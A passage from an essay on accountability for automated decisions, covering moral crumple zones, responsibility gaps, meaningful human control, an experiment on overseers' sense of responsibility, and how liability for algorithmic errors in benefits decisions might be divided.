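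To test caseworkers with planted errors, the tester has to know the right answer. A tester can easily swap two claimants' incomes and see whether the caseworker notices, but planting a wrong risk score is much harder, because a score of 0.2 isn't proved wrong when that claimant turns out to have committed fraud. Planted errors can therefore show whether caseworkers notice bad data, while a statistician is better placed to find out whether the scores are any good. Somebody also has to remove the planted errors before they affect a real claimant.

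### The wrong person to blame, or nobody

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gave Green's worry about blame its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The valve's light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Another instrument indicated too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated called the operators' actions the main factor that turned a fault into a serious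 accident, though it also criticised their training and the control room's design.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The case is less clear than Three Mile Island, because the driver was streaming a television show and could have watched the road. Htin argues that people disengage when they passively monitor a system that usually works. That is a good reason to blame Uber for creating such a job, but it doesn't completely excuse the driver.

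The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that this is not true of machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented a harm, it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for it.

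In a moral crumple zone, someone other than the person blamed deserves at least part of the blame, such as the designers of the light at Three Mile Island. An inquiry can correct this by looking further up the chain. In a responsibility gap, an inquiry could examine everyone involved and find nobody who deserved the blame. People may still want to blame someone, and the person who signed is easy to find, so a responsibility gap can lead to a moral crumple zone.

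The gap is probably narrower than Matthias thought. A developer who can't predict which answers will be wrong may still know that about 2% of them will be. The developer can then decide whether to sell the system, and a deployer can decide whether to use it. It seems fair to hold both responsible for those decisions. The gap remains for failures that nobody had any reason to expect, even at a low rate.

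### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to work out how people could stay in control of such systems, and so avoid responsibility gaps. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they proposed two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
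- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose an official in a benefits office has to approve or reject a computer's recommendations to stop people's payments. Each recommendation comes with a fraud score that the official can't assess. One claimant has a high score because of a large deposit in her bank account. She has written to explain that her sister sent the money for their mother's funeral.

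Tracking depends on whether a good explanation can change the result. If the official reads the letter, confirms the story and overrides the recommendation, the office as a whole has responded to a relevant reason, even though nobody there understands the score. If the official approves every high score, the payments will stop no matter what the recipient writes, so the tracking condition is not met.

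Tracing probably fails in either case, because nobody meets both of its requirements. The official has signed and knows that people may blame them, but doesn't understand what the system can do. The engineers who built it understand it better, but may think the office is responsible, much as SCHUFA said that its partners made the decisions. The office could fix this by appointing somebody who knows how well the scores match the results of investigations and who answers for the decision to keep using the scores.

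That person would not have to approve each case, and a signature on every decision would not be enough for control in this sense. The account leaves open the hard question of whose reasons count. An office that wants to save money and a claimant who needs to pay her rent may disagree about whether a system is tracking the right reasons.

### What makes overseers feel responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. In the experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. They then saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

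An AI system appeared to block actions that it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or only one action to choose from. In the first nine rounds the right action was always available. In the last round the drone crashed whatever they chose. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

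People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The number of actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in how participants ranked on their own responsibility, calculated from the published test statistic. It accounted for about 4% of the variation for the system's responsibility, and the groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the developer. So people who felt less responsible did not clearly shift the blame to the system or the developer.

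The one-action group also prevented more crashes in the first nine rounds, because the AI had left them only the right answer. Going from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

In the last round, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people who had several useless actions to choose from felt more responsible for it than people who had one. Seeming to have a choice was apparently enough to increase their sense of responsibility, so an employer could make staff feel more responsible by giving them a second button, even if it made no difference which one they pressed. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. However, their participants were rating their own responsibility in a simulation, and a court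 or an angry claimant might judge an overseer quite differently.

### Who should be liable

When a system's mistake harms someone, the law could make the person who signed pay, or the organisation that deployed the system, or its developer. Htin approaches the question through a formula that American courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution even though

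*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is how large the loss would be.

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 recommendations a year and 200 are wrong, each costing a claimant £1,500, for a total harm of £300,000. The table compares some precautions using invented numbers. It leaves out any correct recommendations that people reject by mistake.

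| Who takes the precaution | What they do | Cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official who can spot 60% of the errors | Spends 20 more minutes on each case, at £30 an hour | £100,000 | £180,000 |
| An official who cannot judge the outputs | The same | £100,000 | £0 |
| The office | Pays for audits and specialist staff, which prevents a third of the errors | £40,000 | £100,000 |
| The developer | Improves the system for 40 such offices, which prevents a quarter of the errors | £200,000 | £3 million |

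On these numbers, it would be negligent for everyone except the second official to do nothing.

The case for making the signer liable is that the signer often knows the particular case and is the last person who can stop a mistake. Liability also prevents everyone from claiming that somebody else was checking, as it does with lawyers' signatures. But an official who refuses to sign may lose their job. Htin points out that social workers can be blamed for ignoring the algorithm if a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they obey it. It seems fair to hold signers liable only for what they control, such as whether they read the claimant's letter and whether they told the truth about checking.

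The deployer chooses the system, sets the workload, picks the overseers and keeps whatever money the system saves. Htin would treat deployers as negligent if they put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do. For example, a court could make judges write down their own reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score. Htin also thinks deployers should train staff on how the system fails. The main weakness of blaming deployers is that they may know little about how the system works, as with the banks that used SCHUFA's scores.

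The developer is often the only one who can fix the system, and one fix can help every customer. Htin proposes that if a system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts should presume that the developer was negligent unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risks. This would help victims who cannot find out what went wrong inside a model. But a developer could document its compliance thoroughly and still sell a system that often fails. Courts could reduce this problem by also asking developers for measured error rates.

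According to Htin, the EU's Product Liability Directive contains a similar presumption when a system's complexity makes it too difficult for victims to explain how it harmed them. However, the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who lost only a benefit payment.

Htin prefers negligence to *strict liability*, which would make developers pay even if they had been careful. Htin argues that strict liability could discourage innovation and be especially hard on developers who give their models away. This concern is reasonable, but under a negligence rule victims bear the losses from any harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented. They are the people least able to do anything about the system, and many never chose to use it.

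For decisions about benefits, loans and jobs, the law should probably make the deployer compensate the victim whether or not anyone was at fault, and let the deployer recover the money from the developer if the system was defective. Someone whose benefits were stopped would then have to deal only with the office that stopped them, and would not have to prove who made the mistake. A large agency could write the right to recover the money into its contract with the developer, but a small charity couldn't negotiate such terms with a major AI company, so the law would have to give it that right.
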